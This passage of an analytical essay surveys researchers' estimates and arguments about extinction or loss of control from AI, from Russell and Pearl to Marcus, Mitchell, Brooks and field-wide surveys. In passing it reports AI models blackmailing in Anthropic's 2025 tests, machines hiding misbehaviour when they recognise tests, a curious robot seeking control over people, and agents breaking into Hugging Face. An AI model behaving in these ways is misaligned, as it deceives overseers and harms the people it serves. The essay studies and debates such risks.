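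Counting deaths alone would give a much lower limit than Russell's, even though his may look extreme. He makes extinction only ten to a hundred times less acceptable than a meltdown. The World Health Organization expected Chernobyl to kill up to about 4,000 of the people most exposed to it, and eight billion deaths are two million times as many.

It is harder to see how a developer could show that it had met the limit. Koch gives the accepted risk of a meltdown as one in a million a year instead of one in ten million, and meltdowns have been more frequent than either figure implies. At least five power reactors have melted down, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about one meltdown for every 4,000. Those were older designs, but engineers understood their physics far better than anyone understands a superintelligence.

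A proof of safety can also contain a mistake. Suppose one such proof in a thousand is seriously wrong, and in those cases there is a 1 percent chance of extinction within the year. The risk from errors alone is then one in 100,000, a thousand times Russell's higher limit. His standard would therefore amount to a ban on superintelligence for the foreseeable future, and he signed a call for such a ban in October 2025. He told a World Economic Forum podcast that companies shouldn't build AI with general human-level ability until they know how to "retain power over something more powerful than you forever".

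### Pearl's curious robot

Judea Pearl doesn't give a number and thinks nobody can. When the podcaster Sam Harris told him in January 2026 that the heads of AI companies put the risk at 20 percent, Pearl replied that there is no technical instrument for predicting whether people can control AI, according to the interview transcript, StationLM's *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026). Under Russell's standard, that answer would be enough to stop a developer. Pearl is still working on the theory that AI would need, because he wants to understand human thought.

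Pearl's theory of cause and effect has three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. In Peterman's *Turing Award Winner*, he explains them using smoking as an example. At the lowest level, someone observes how long smokers live. At the next, they ask what would happen to people who were made to smoke five packs a day, which takes an experiment or some assumption about causes to answer. At the top, they ask how an 80-year-old who has smoked all his life would be doing if he hadn't. Pearl proved that data from one level can't answer questions from a higher one without further assumptions.

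ChatGPT seemed to contradict this. With some prompting, it correctly explained to Pearl why a prisoner shot by two riflemen would still have died if one of them had held his fire. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), Pearl argues that a language model learns from text whose writers had already worked out the causes, so it can reproduce their conclusions without a causal model of its own. Like LeCun, he therefore doubts that larger language models will lead to human-level AI. "Maybe it's a blessing that ChatGPT is so stupid," he told Mackenzie, but his doubt gives him no lasting comfort.

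Pearl expects the danger to come from a machine that learns causes for itself, as a baby does by playing with toys in its crib. He told Peterman that babies are restless until they feel in control of their surroundings. A robot with the same urge would notice that people "seem to work outside my control" and might blackmail them or turn them into pets. Hinton expects machines to seek control as a subgoal of some other task, whereas in Pearl's scenario designers build in the urge on purpose because they want a machine that explores. Schmidhuber hopes that a curious AI will protect people because they are interesting, but such an AI might also try to control them, as a baby does with its toys.

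Pearl used to feel safe about AI. He told Mackenzie that people take their chances with teenagers, and education usually works, but that AI would be like teenagers who are a hundred million times faster. He also said that *Homo sapiens* wiped out the other kinds of human. That is a somewhat better precedent than Hinton's comparison with chickens, because Neanderthals were intelligent too, but researchers still dispute how much *Homo sapiens* contributed to their disappearance.

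The weak point is the claim that a machine must crave control to learn causes. Pearl's mathematics requires data from experiments, but anyone can carry them out. Doctors learn what a drug does by reading about trials they had no part in, and an AI could propose experiments for people to run. Pearl believes that without such curiosity a machine would lack human autonomy and so wouldn't be fully intelligent. A company that wanted only a good scientist could build one without that autonomy, as Bengio recommends.

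When Harris also asked him about Russell's remedy, Pearl called it "a nice frame" but saw nothing to stop a new species from getting around such guidelines. This is not quite fair to Russell, whose machine has no guidelines to get around, because its objective is to learn what people want. Pearl's point holds if the machine's objective can change. He told Mackenzie that a machine able to revise its theories by trying small modifications might try dominating the world in the same way, "decide it's fun", and keep doing it.

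He also raised a more hopeful possibility with Peterman, wondering aloud whether a just and almighty robot might be a good thing, since people have lived with imagined gods for so long. He said he had not thought of this before. If people could never remove the robot, they would permanently lose control, much as with Hinton's AI mothers.

### Aaronson's Faust parameter

Scott Aaronson, a specialist in quantum complexity theory, which studies what quantum computers can and can't do efficiently, was spending a year at OpenAI working on AI safety when Filan (2023) interviewed him. Early in 2023 he wrote on his blog about his "Faust parameter", the risk of existential catastrophe he would run if the reward were finding out the answers to the deepest questions people have asked. He put it at up to 2 percent. Readers misread this as an estimate that the chance of an AI catastrophe was about 2 percent,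 and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked him why it was so low.

One of the two numbers is the risk a person would accept, and the other is the risk they think exists. A climber who would accept a 2 percent chance of dying to reach a summit might think the risk is 0.1 percent and set off, or 30 percent and stay at home.

Aaronson then gave an estimate in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, also about 2 percent, for the probability that the generative AI race plays "a central causal role in the extinction of humanity". He puts the chance of existential catastrophe from all causes in the coming century far above 2 percent, and expects AI to be involved somehow because it will be involved in everything. He imagines survivors around a fire arguing about how much AI had to do with the catastrophe. His estimate would be much higher if it counted every catastrophe in which AI played a part.

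Aaronson acknowledges that some of his reasons for not being more afraid of AI are personal. Bullies tormented him at school for being clever, and he won't join in fearing a mind because it is intelligent and strange. His main argument is against the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. He accepts that a brilliant machine could care only about paperclips, but thinks it would take deliberate effort to separate intelligence from sensible goals that completely. He argues that education tends to improve people's goals as well as their abilities, and that in the Second World War the more moral side attracted the better scientists. He also notes that ChatGPT doesn't have one fixed goal.

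The war is a poor test, since the Soviet Union was also on the winning side and education worked on human beings, who start with some sympathy for one another. Russell's irrigation machine could learn all of moral philosophy and use it only to predict when the villagers would complain. The remark about ChatGPT is a bigger problem for Russell's argument, which applies to every kind of machine because it assumes that the machine optimizes. It is an open question how far that assumption holds for the systems companies build, and a model trained on human writing may not resemble an ideal maximizer. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, commented under the essay that reducing the risk would be much easier if AI systems really did stick to the objective people gave them.

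Aaronson concluded that research should proceed with extreme caution. The Faust parameter alone would make this a close call, because the risk he saw was already as high as the risk he would accept, and AI might not answer the great questions. He favors proceeding because he believes AI is at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity as in destroying it. If other dangers carry a 5 percent risk of extinction, and AI adds two percentage points and removes two, the total stays at 5 percent and people get AI's benefits with no added risk. The argument depends on a guess about how likely AI is to save humanity, which is no better founded than the guess about how likely it is to cause extinction. Aaronson's bargain would also put everyone at risk, whereas Faust wagered only his own soul. If Aaronson's 2 percent covers a century, it is about 20,000 times Russell's higher limit.

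He wrote the essay in March 2023, about a week before OpenAI released GPT-4, so the figure reflects his view of a much weaker technology than today's. In a later talk, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, Aaronson said that many of his friends are terrified, some more than 90 percent confident of disaster and few below 10 percent. He presented the outcome they fear as one of several possibilities that smart people take seriously.

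### Vardi's "screwed"

Moshe Vardi of Rice University has spent almost fifty years on automated reasoning, including methods for proving that a computer system does what its specification requires. Such a proof would not help in Russell's valley scenario, where the machine meets its specification perfectly. But Vardi's fear has little to do with misbehaving machines. When Shapira pressed him in *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives* for the chance that AI kills everyone by 2050, Vardi first declined to give a number, then agreed to "less than one percent." He put the chance of people being "screwed" at 50 percent.

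By that he means mass unemployment, resentment, and people who no longer learn to think because a machine does it for them. He doubts that AI will match people by 2030 but wouldn't bet against it by 2050, so his low figure for extinction doesn't depend on AI staying weak. He thinks people would have to be "incredible idiots" to let things go that far, and that treaties and two-person launch rules have so far contained nuclear weapons. He also signed the 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but told Shapira that he signed because he wants society to have a say over the technology, not necessarily because he agreed with every line.

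Vardi said he would ignore a one in a million chance of dying on the three-hour drive from Houston to Austin, but wouldn't go if the chance were 1 percent. During the conversation he noticed that he had always taken the question to be about an AI that decides to destroy humanity. He began to consider that people might cause the destruction using AI, for instance if China and the United States gave AI control of their nuclear forces and then quarreled. He didn't give a new figure for that possibility.

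## Doubt from outside deep learning: Gary Marcus, Melanie Mitchell and Rodney Brooks

Gary Marcus, much like Vardi, distinguishes human extinction from smaller catastrophes. He thinks AI is very unlikely to kill everyone but could easily kill a great many people. He once founded a machine learning company, later bought by Uber, and he has criticized large language models for years. LeCun makes similar criticisms and finds the weaknesses of today's systems reassuring, but Marcus finds them alarming because people are giving these systems important jobs they aren't good enough to do.

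### Extinction and the death of one person in a hundred

In his 2023 essay *p(doom)*, Marcus distinguishes p(doom), the chance that humans go extinct soon, "say in the next hundred years", from p(catastrophe), the chance of an incident that kills 1 percent or more of the population. That would be about 80 million people today, a terrible loss but one from which humanity could recover. By his count, Covid killed about one person in a thousand, a tenth of his threshold. His "catastrophe" is much less severe than the extinction or permanent loss of control that the word means elsewhere in these debates.

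He gave no percentage for the second danger, saying only that it seemed "a lot higher" than the first. In one of his examples, criminals bet against the stock market and use AI to shut down the American power grid and internet. The United States wrongly blames Russia, and the two countries go to war. He told the news agency AFP a similar story that June, adding, "Extinction? I don't know," according to Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*. In the same interview, which CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) also carried, he said extinction didn't much concern him "at least for now" because the scenarios were not concrete.

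His two probabilities also depend on different conditions. People usually discuss the chance of doom given superintelligence, which may be far off. Marcus cares more about the chance of catastrophe given widespread use of AI, which is already happening. What he says about the power grid doesn't depend on superintelligence ever arriving.

Aryeh Englander, a doctoral student whom Marcus consulted for the essay, pointed out that such a probability matters only if it could change a decision. A government that would act the same way at 10 percent as at 90 percent gains nothing from a more exact figure in between. By that standard, Marcus's later change of mind was more important than it looks, because his estimate crossed 1 percent, a level of risk that Bengio calls unacceptable.

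### How his figure rose to 3 percent

In May 2025 Marcus debated Liron Shapira, the podcaster who also questioned Vardi. Metacast's *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* (2025) gives Shapira's p(doom) as 50 percent and Marcus's as "less than 1%". Two months later Marcus's estimate was "maybe 3%", as he explains in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*.

Marcus gave Elon Musk as his reason. On 9 July 2025 Musk introduced Grok 4, a language model from his company xAI, and said he had more or less reconciled himself to the possibility that AI would turn out badly, since he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". Around the same time, Grok praised Hitler and described sexual violence, and Marcus took xAI's explanation as a sign that the company was controlling the model by trial and error. He listed what it might take to do damage on a planetary scale: one person with influence over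 governments and public information, devoted followers, a worldwide physical presence, a powerful AI that he can't fully control, and indifference to the consequences. Marcus concluded that Musk, who also wanted to build tens of billions of robots, fit this description.

This route to disaster requires robots, but not malice or superintelligence. Marcus put the chance of Musk having a billion robots this decade near zero, and not much higher in the next. He also thought Grok was nowhere near clever enough to plan world domination, and was still "betting on Team Human".

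Marcus's move from 1 percent to 3 roughly triples the odds that nobody survives. He describes a route he hadn't taken seriously before, and adding a route can raise a probability without any unusual evidence, so the increase isn't necessarily an overreaction to one badly behaved chatbot. But the route leads mainly to his other category, catastrophe. His closing warning is that a reckless person could spread an AI that causes "significant harm to the world", which is a reason to raise p(catastrophe), and he doesn't explain why it should also triple the chance of extinction.

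Marcus gave no time limit for his 3 percent estimate. If he still had a century in mind, it implies a yearly risk of 0.03 percent, about 1/34 of the yearly risk implied by Hinton's answer on Newsnight. Marcus's yearly risk would still be about 30,000 times the higher of Russell's two limits, so Russell would consider the estimate from one of the best-known critics of AI doom grounds for a ban.

### Why it is hard to kill everyone

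After leaving Anthropic, Jacob Coxon told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might be gone in five years. Marcus (2026) responded on 10 September with the post *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, in which he defends Coxon against attacks on his character and accepts his account of what laboratory employees believe. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes an earlier reaction in which Marcus found Coxon's account of the laboratories plausible but disagreed about the timing. Marcus doubts that technical staff know much about how the rest of the world works, including how wars work.

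In the post, Marcus separates several claims that Coxon's forecast depends on. Machines would have to be trying to take over, and he doesn't believe that present systems are or that any coming soon will be. They would have to be superintelligent, which he says is not true yet, "though presumably true eventually". People would have to fail to unplug them. Even then, he says, someone has to explain how a hostile superintelligence would kill every last human, and he has never seen anyone do that well. He thinks the best attempt is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but he finds its account of how the killing would happen weak.

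Over the long run, Marcus mainly doubts that AI would have the means to cause human extinction. His doubts about its motive and capability concern the next few years, so they support his denial that it will cause extinction by 2030 much better than they support a low probability for the century.

He argues that the means are lacking because people live all over the globe, differ genetically, and are resourceful. Some people will resist a virus that kills most of its victims, and many islands and mountain villages will escape a war that destroys the large cities. The arithmetic supports his argument as long as the defenses are independent. Suppose humanity consists of 50 isolated groups, and an attacker has an independent 90 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 50 is 0.9^50, or about half a percent.

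But a single cause could defeat all the defenses at once. If there is a 20 percent chance that the attacker can find and kill anyone it looks for, the chance of extinction is at least 20 percent, however many groups there are. An attacker that has won can also come back for the survivors. The half-percent calculation suits a pandemic or a nuclear war, which eventually ends, better than it suits an opponent that stays.

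Marcus also assumes a war, but people wiped out the moa without one. Hunters and loggers did the same to the passenger pigeon within about a hundred years, though billions of the birds had lived across half of North America. People are far more resourceful than birds, but being spread out is little protection against a competitor that gradually takes the land, which is how Moravec imagined people disappearing.

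Marcus's own 2023 essay contains an objection to the 2026 post. He admitted there that his failure to think of a convincing way for machines to kill everyone didn't show that there was none. He called that inference an argument from poverty of the imagination and said such arguments had a poor record, since people had once been unable to imagine aircraft or nuclear weapons. Asking for a detailed scenario is reasonable when the other side claims that extinction is nearly certain or due by 2030, but the lack of one is a much weaker reason to put the risk near zero over a century.

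His argument doesn't address one half of the usual definition of catastrophe, in which people survive but lose control. A superintelligence could rule over eight billion people without killing any of them, and living in a remote mountain village wouldn't help anyone overrule it. Marcus is less confident than LeCun that humans would stay in control. In 2023 he accused LeCun of circular reasoning for concluding that humans will always set the agenda because they will be able to set it. He wrote that everyone wants to build an AI that behaves like a brilliant assistant with no ambitions, and that the question is whether they can. He said "we haven't a clue" whether a superintelligence would try to dominate people.

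Marcus says the warnings make matters worse. In the 2026 post, he says that each one brings the leading companies billions more in investment, and that a decade of such talk has helped concentrate power in them. He may be right about the money, but investors' reactions don't make extinction any less likely. That month he called it absurd to say that humans will be extinct in five years and "equally absurd" to say that everything will be fine, according to La Nación's *El apocalipsis de nunca acabar*. He is also critical of the companies. In October he predicted that AI would cost lives and said that self-regulation and the White House's safety plans were not enough, according to Moriarty (2026), *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

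### Mitchell on superintelligence without common sense

Melanie Mitchell disputes an earlier step, the idea that a superintelligence would pursue the wrong goal. She made her argument in the New York Times in October 2019, in reply to Russell's book *Human Compatible*. Russell had described a superintelligent machine that is asked to return carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level and concludes that the easiest way is to get rid of people.

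Mitchell finds the idea of this machine incoherent, because it is supposed to surpass humans in everything, including social skills, yet lacks the common sense to see that people who ask for a cleaner atmosphere don't want to die. She argues that human intelligence is a tightly integrated system, in which problem-solving can't easily be separated from emotions, desires, a sense of self and an understanding of other people. Russell's story removes the social understanding but keeps the problem-solving. In her 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, she applies the same criticism to the orthogonality thesis, which Aaronson also rejects.

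The usual reply is that knowing what people want is different from wanting it. Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, made this point in a 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. A con artist understands what his victim wants and uses that understanding to rob her. People know that sex evolved because it produces children, but they use contraception anyway, without feeling that they have misunderstood anything. Russell's climate machine could likewise know exactly why its owners would be horrified and still base its actions only on the carbon dioxide level.

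This reply defeats the simple version of Mitchell's argument, in which the machine fails because it misunderstands a sentence. Language models have since provided evidence for both sides. They usually understand carelessly worded requests, which suggests that she was right to expect such understanding to come with general ability. But in blackmail tests that Anthropic published in 2025, some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then did it.

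In the stronger version of her argument, minds can't become generally intelligent without acquiring something like human attachments, so a brilliant machine that cares only about carbon dioxide can't exist. The evidence comes from humans, the only generally intelligent beings available to study, who all share one evolutionary history. Even so, some of them understand others' feelings well but are barely moved by them. The argument is also less reassuring than it first seems, because humans also want freedom, status and survival. A machine that needed the full set of human desires would avoid Russell's problem but might have Pearl's, a craving for control.

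Her doubt is therefore mainly about motive. It is also partly about capability, because she thinks human-level AI needs much more than problem-solving and will be correspondingly harder to build. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a related point about capability. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, quotes him as saying that intelligence is not a quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to geniuses to machines. In Pinker's view, every intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

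Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that AI will at some point surpass human ability. He assumes the trend will continue, which sceptics about capability dispute. Pinker's description isn't especially reassuring even if it is correct, because a system that was superhuman at hacking, persuasion and biology but hopeless at plumbing could still do enormous harm. Pinker's remark about experiments is more useful, because it suggests that a machine would need experiments, which take time, to develop a new weapon.

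### Brooks on how long things take

Rodney Brooks argues mainly that dangerous AI is a long way off. In a 2014 essay, he wrote that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. He thought that thirty years of work might, with spectacular luck, produce machines with the intentions of a lizard. He doesn't seem to have given a percentage.

He explained the mistake more fully in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), citing the researcher Roy Amara's rule that people overestimate what a new technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. He illustrates the rule with GPS. The United States launched the first satellites in 1978 to help its forces deliver munitions accurately. The program was nearly canceled several times and had its first real military success only in 1991, but people now use GPS for things its designers never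 considered.

Brooks also thinks observers infer too much from an AI system's good performance. If a person can tell you that a photograph shows people playing frisbee, you can assume that the person knows roughly how big a frisbee is and whether you can eat one. The image-labeling systems of 2017 could produce the caption but could not answer those questions. Today's language models answer them easily, so the example is outdated, though a system may still fail at tasks close to those it does well.

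Brooks's point about deployment has held up better. Software can be copied for almost nothing, but machinery is expensive to replace, so old equipment stays in use for decades. He described factories that still ran computers on Windows 3.0, which Microsoft released in 1990. An AI that wanted to do without people would need machines to mine, build and repair everything it depends on. A million capable robots, doubling in number every year, would take ten years to reach a billion. Hinton assumed the same delay when he said that AI might keep people around for a while to run the power stations.

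The argument limits how soon an AI could survive without people, which supports Marcus's view about 2030. It doesn't limit how fast an AI could gain influence. ChatGPT gained its huge audience without anyone building a robot, and a system that works through computers can use existing power stations, banks and employees.

Brooks's last reason for doubt is that people will see the danger coming. He complains that Hollywood adds one invention to an otherwise unchanged world. In *Bicentennial Man* (1999), for example, a humanoid robot serves breakfast to a man reading a printed newspaper. Brooks argues that the world would change along with its machines. Somewhat less clever and less hostile machines would come before a superintelligence that wanted to be rid of people, and merely grumpy ones would come before those. People would have plenty of practice with these earlier machines and would change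 the technology as they went.

This resembles LeCun's reliance on gradual progress, but adds the claim that people will get several chances to respond to danger. If ten serious warnings come before the dangerous system, and each has a 30 percent chance of making people fix the problem, the chance that they fix it in time is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 percent. This figure holds only if people's responses to the warnings are independent. If rivalry between companies or countries keeps people from acting on the first warning, it will probably keep them from acting on the tenth. Some of the machines may also hide their grumpiness when they recognize a test.

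Brooks doubts the timing, and he uses his argument about warnings to question whether a hostile machine would ever have the means to cause a catastrophe. He says much less than Mitchell about why such a machine would or wouldn't want to harm anyone.

### What a low figure requires

The three doubts apply to different steps in one chain of events, so we can see how much each lowers the risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this century there is a 90 percent chance of superintelligence, a 20 percent chance that it then turns against human wishes, a 50 percent chance that people fail to stop it, and a 10 percent chance that a takeover kills everyone. Each probability is conditional on the ones before it. The chance of losing control is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 9 percent, and the chance of extinction is 0.9 percent.

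| Change to the example | Loss of control | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 9% | 0.9% |
| Superintelligence is certain to arrive | 10% | 1% |
| It turns against people in only 2% of cases (Mitchell) | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| People fail to stop it in only 5% of cases (Brooks) | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| A takeover kills everyone in 90% of cases | 9% | 8.1% |

The unchanged example gives an extinction figure close to the one Marcus held in May 2025, and a figure for loss of control just below Hinton's range. Marcus's argument that people are hard to kill off concerns only the last input, and changing that input changes the extinction figure ninefold without affecting loss of control. The chance of *either* outcome is below 1 percent only if Mitchell or Brooks is also largely right, or if superintelligence is very unlikely this century, which Marcus doesn't claim.

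The progress of 2025 and 2026 mostly affects the first input. As with Hinton's figures, an earlier arrival raises the risk over the next few years much more than the risk over the century, for which the input was already 90 percent. The delays Brooks describes may still make extinction by 2030 practically impossible. But his forecast of a few hundred years looks much less plausible than it did in 2014, at least for software that plans and acts. The recent gains have been largest in mathematics and programming, as LeCun concedes, and they are weaker evidence of how fast anyone can build mines and power stations.

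Mitchell expects greater understanding to bring better sense, so better capabilities don't show that she is wrong about motives. Evidence on that has to come from what capable systems do when their instructions differ from what people want. In the most discussed case so far, AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which is also the kind of trouble Brooks said would come first.

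## Other machine learning researchers and the field as a whole

Marcus, Mitchell and Brooks each doubt a particular step on the way to catastrophe. Most other machine learning researchers who have spoken about the danger also give reasons for their views, but only some give a probability. Surveys of the field have collected thousands of probability estimates but few reasons.

### No concrete path to harm

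Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep learning team, said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. That was mainly a point about timing, like Brooks's. In June 2023 he raised a different objection, saying he didn't understand how AI could cause human extinction and asking people who believed it could to explain.

The usual explanation of how AI could cause a catastrophe is an engineered virus. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts this in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. He says the temperature, the order of the steps and the surroundings must all be right, and compares the process to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the structure collapse.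 He thinks a virus designed by AI would probably fail, since otherwise designing drugs would be easy.

Biologists can test parts of this objection, which makes it better than a general complaint about missing details. But it mostly concerns a single attempt, and as with the defences in Bengio's chain, small chances add up over many attempts. Still, each attempt takes a laboratory, materials and time, so people would have many chances to notice. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies in the same article that a much smarter AI could trick a scientist into doing the work, because scientists already ask AI which experiments to run. Marcus's point that killing everyone is hard would still apply in that case.

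Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Probabilities such as Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" or a figure of 0.01 percent don't meet this standard, whereas a definite prediction that AI will kill everyone by 2030 does, because it would be false if anyone were alive in 2031.

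### Attention taken from present harms

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford led the creation of ImageNet, the image dataset used in the contest that Hinton and his students won in 2012. She told the Guardian in November 2023 that she was more concerned about risks that already exist. Kyunghyun Cho of New York University, who worked with Bengio on the attention mechanism that modern language models use, complained the same year that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from other issues.

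In a 2018 essay, *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, Michael Jordan of Berkeley gave an example of what such talk can draw attention away from. When his wife was pregnant, an ultrasound showed white spots around the baby's heart, and a geneticist told them that the risk of Down syndrome had risen to one in 20. Jordan found that the link between the spots and the syndrome came from a British study done ten years earlier on a machine with a lower resolution. The newer machine was probably showing specks that the old one would have missed, and the geneticist recalled that diagnoses had gone up when the new machine arrived. The couple declined a further test, which carried a small risk of killing the fetus, and the baby was healthy. Jordan thought that many other parents had accepted the test on the same bad evidence.

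The fault lay in how data moved between hospitals, not in any machine's intelligence, so research on superintelligence would not have found it. That is a good reason to pay engineers to work on such systems, but it isn't evidence of how likely extinction is. Li, Cho and Jordan don't seem to have published percentages, and someone could agree with all three about research funding and still put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent.

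### Gradual displacement of people

David Krueger, the former student who pressed Bengio about AI risk, is a machine learning professor and runs Evitable, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI. He told the Los Angeles Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), that people increasingly let AI make decisions, including whom to kill in a war, and that "we are handing over more and more power to it."

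Krueger and David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto developed the argument with other researchers in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers, soldiers and audiences. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions have less reason to serve people, and people lose their leverage over them. A government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies can neglect its schools without going broke, and several oil states are already in a similar position.

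In this scenario, every AI system could do exactly what its owner asked, so Bengio's Scientist AI and Russell's uncertain machine would not prevent the outcome. Moravec described a version in which robots outbid people for land, but he thought people should accept it.

Norway is a partial counterexample because it became rich from oil and remained a democracy. Its institutions were strong before the oil arrived, which suggests that people can keep their influence if they secure it early. But Norway's government still needs its citizens for nearly everything except oil revenue, while Krueger and Duvenaud describe a world that could do without people's work altogether.

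Duvenaud told Shapira in April 2025 that his p(doom) was 85 percent. Much of that figure probably reflects the outcome he studies, in which people lose power slowly. His estimate can't be compared directly with Marcus's 3 percent, which refers to extinction.

### Misaligned goals

People who worry about the goals AI systems will have tend to work in or near the companies that build them. One is Ilya Sutskever, who with Hinton built the network that won the ImageNet contest. In 2023, while chief scientist at OpenAI, he explained that training a model on people's ratings works only as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. A rater can check a recipe, but may approve a thousand-page chip design because it looks right. In a passage reproduced in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, Sutskever expects that people won't be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves.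 He warned that superintelligence could lead to disempowerment or extinction, but the passage gives no probability.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent that rating method, has given several estimates. In 2023 he saw a 20 percent chance that most humans die within ten years of the building of AI that makes human labor obsolete, and a 46 percent chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future by then. He put the chance of AI takeover at about 20 percent, so takeover accounts for less than half of the 46 percent. A newspaper could report either 20 or 46 percent as his p(doom). The same year, Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind put the chance that she would die because of AI before 2100 at "like 20 percent or something".

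Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his probability of AI catastrophe was above 80 percent, up from about 20 percent two years before. By Bayes' rule, a change that large requires evidence at least 16 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. ChatGPT was a surprise, but it is hard to see how it could have been evidence that strong. He may instead have changed his mind about the arguments or decided that his earlier figure was careless.

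More researchers from the laboratories spoke on camera to Palisade Research in 2026. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more and called that absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade acknowledges that it found its interviewees through its own contacts, that most of those who agreed to be interviewed had something to say, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews therefore show that some people inside the companies hold such views, but not how common those views are.

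### What the field answers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people from October 2023. The group surveyed another 1,580 in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026.

The main question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports this wording and the 2023 results. The question is close to the definition of catastrophe used for the award winners and has no time limit. Other respondents in 2023 received one of two variants.

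| Survey | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| October 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| October 2023 | The same, because people can't control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 18.3% |

The third row is a reason not to rely heavily on these figures. Disasters caused by people's inability to control AI are a subset of all the disasters AI could cause, so they can't be more likely than the whole set, yet the median estimate for them was twice as high. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a cause seems to make a disaster easier to imagine.

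Changing the wording thus doubled the median, and the 14 months between the two surveys apparently did too. The second doubling overstates the shift in opinion, since the mean rose by only about two points. Most people answer with round numbers such as 1, 5 and 10, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when a few people in the middle move up. In December 2024, 51 percent of respondents gave 10 percent or more across all versions of the question, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). If slightly fewer had done so, the pooled median would have stayed below 10.

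ChatGPT doesn't seem to have alarmed the whole field as it alarmed Hinton and Bengio. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, conducted before ChatGPT's release, 48 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would turn out "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". A year later 38 percent did, according to the passage that IFLScience quotes from the 2023 paper. The fall may not reflect a change in opinion, because AI Impacts invited researchers who had published in two conferences in 2022 and in six conferences and journals in 2023.

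Researchers' median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people moved up from 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2047 and then 2042 in later surveys. The 2024 respondents gave 2098 as the date when machines could take over every occupation. AI Impacts finds it unclear why 2042 and 2098 are so far apart.

### Why the mean is higher than the median

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked from lowest to highest. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, so it also depends on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. If nine researchers say 5 percent and one says 95 percent, the median is 5 percent and the mean is 14 percent.

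Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the survey's quartiles for December 2024 as 1, 10 and 25 percent. The overall mean was 18.3 percent, so the most worried quarter of respondents must have averaged between about 37 and 62 percent. The lower figure assumes that the other three quarters answered as high as the quartiles allow, averaging 1, 10 and 25 percent, and the higher figure assumes that they answered as low as possible, averaging 0, 1 and 10 percent. So about one researcher in four holds a view close to Hinton's private one.

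The median is a fair measure of what a typical researcher thinks. The mean is better for someone who is deciding on precautions and trusts every respondent equally, because ignoring the people who say 60 percent amounts to assuming that they are wrong. But the mean also gives full weight to anyone who answered 100 percent without much thought.

About three quarters of respondents put the risk at 1 percent or more, so Hanania goes a little too far in concluding that the field can't agree on anything. LeCun's estimate is in the lowest quarter of responses. Bengio's 20 percent is above the median but not in the top quarter, and Hinton's public range begins at the median. Researchers whom newspapers call "doomers" give about the same estimate as the typical author of a conference paper.

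Aaronson's estimate has changed more than the field's. He put the probability of doom at 2 percent in 2023, and in an October 2026 interview he gave 5 to 50 percent, depending on how one defines doom. He now counts every scenario in which people doom themselves and AI plays a causal role, so part of the increase comes from a broader definition.

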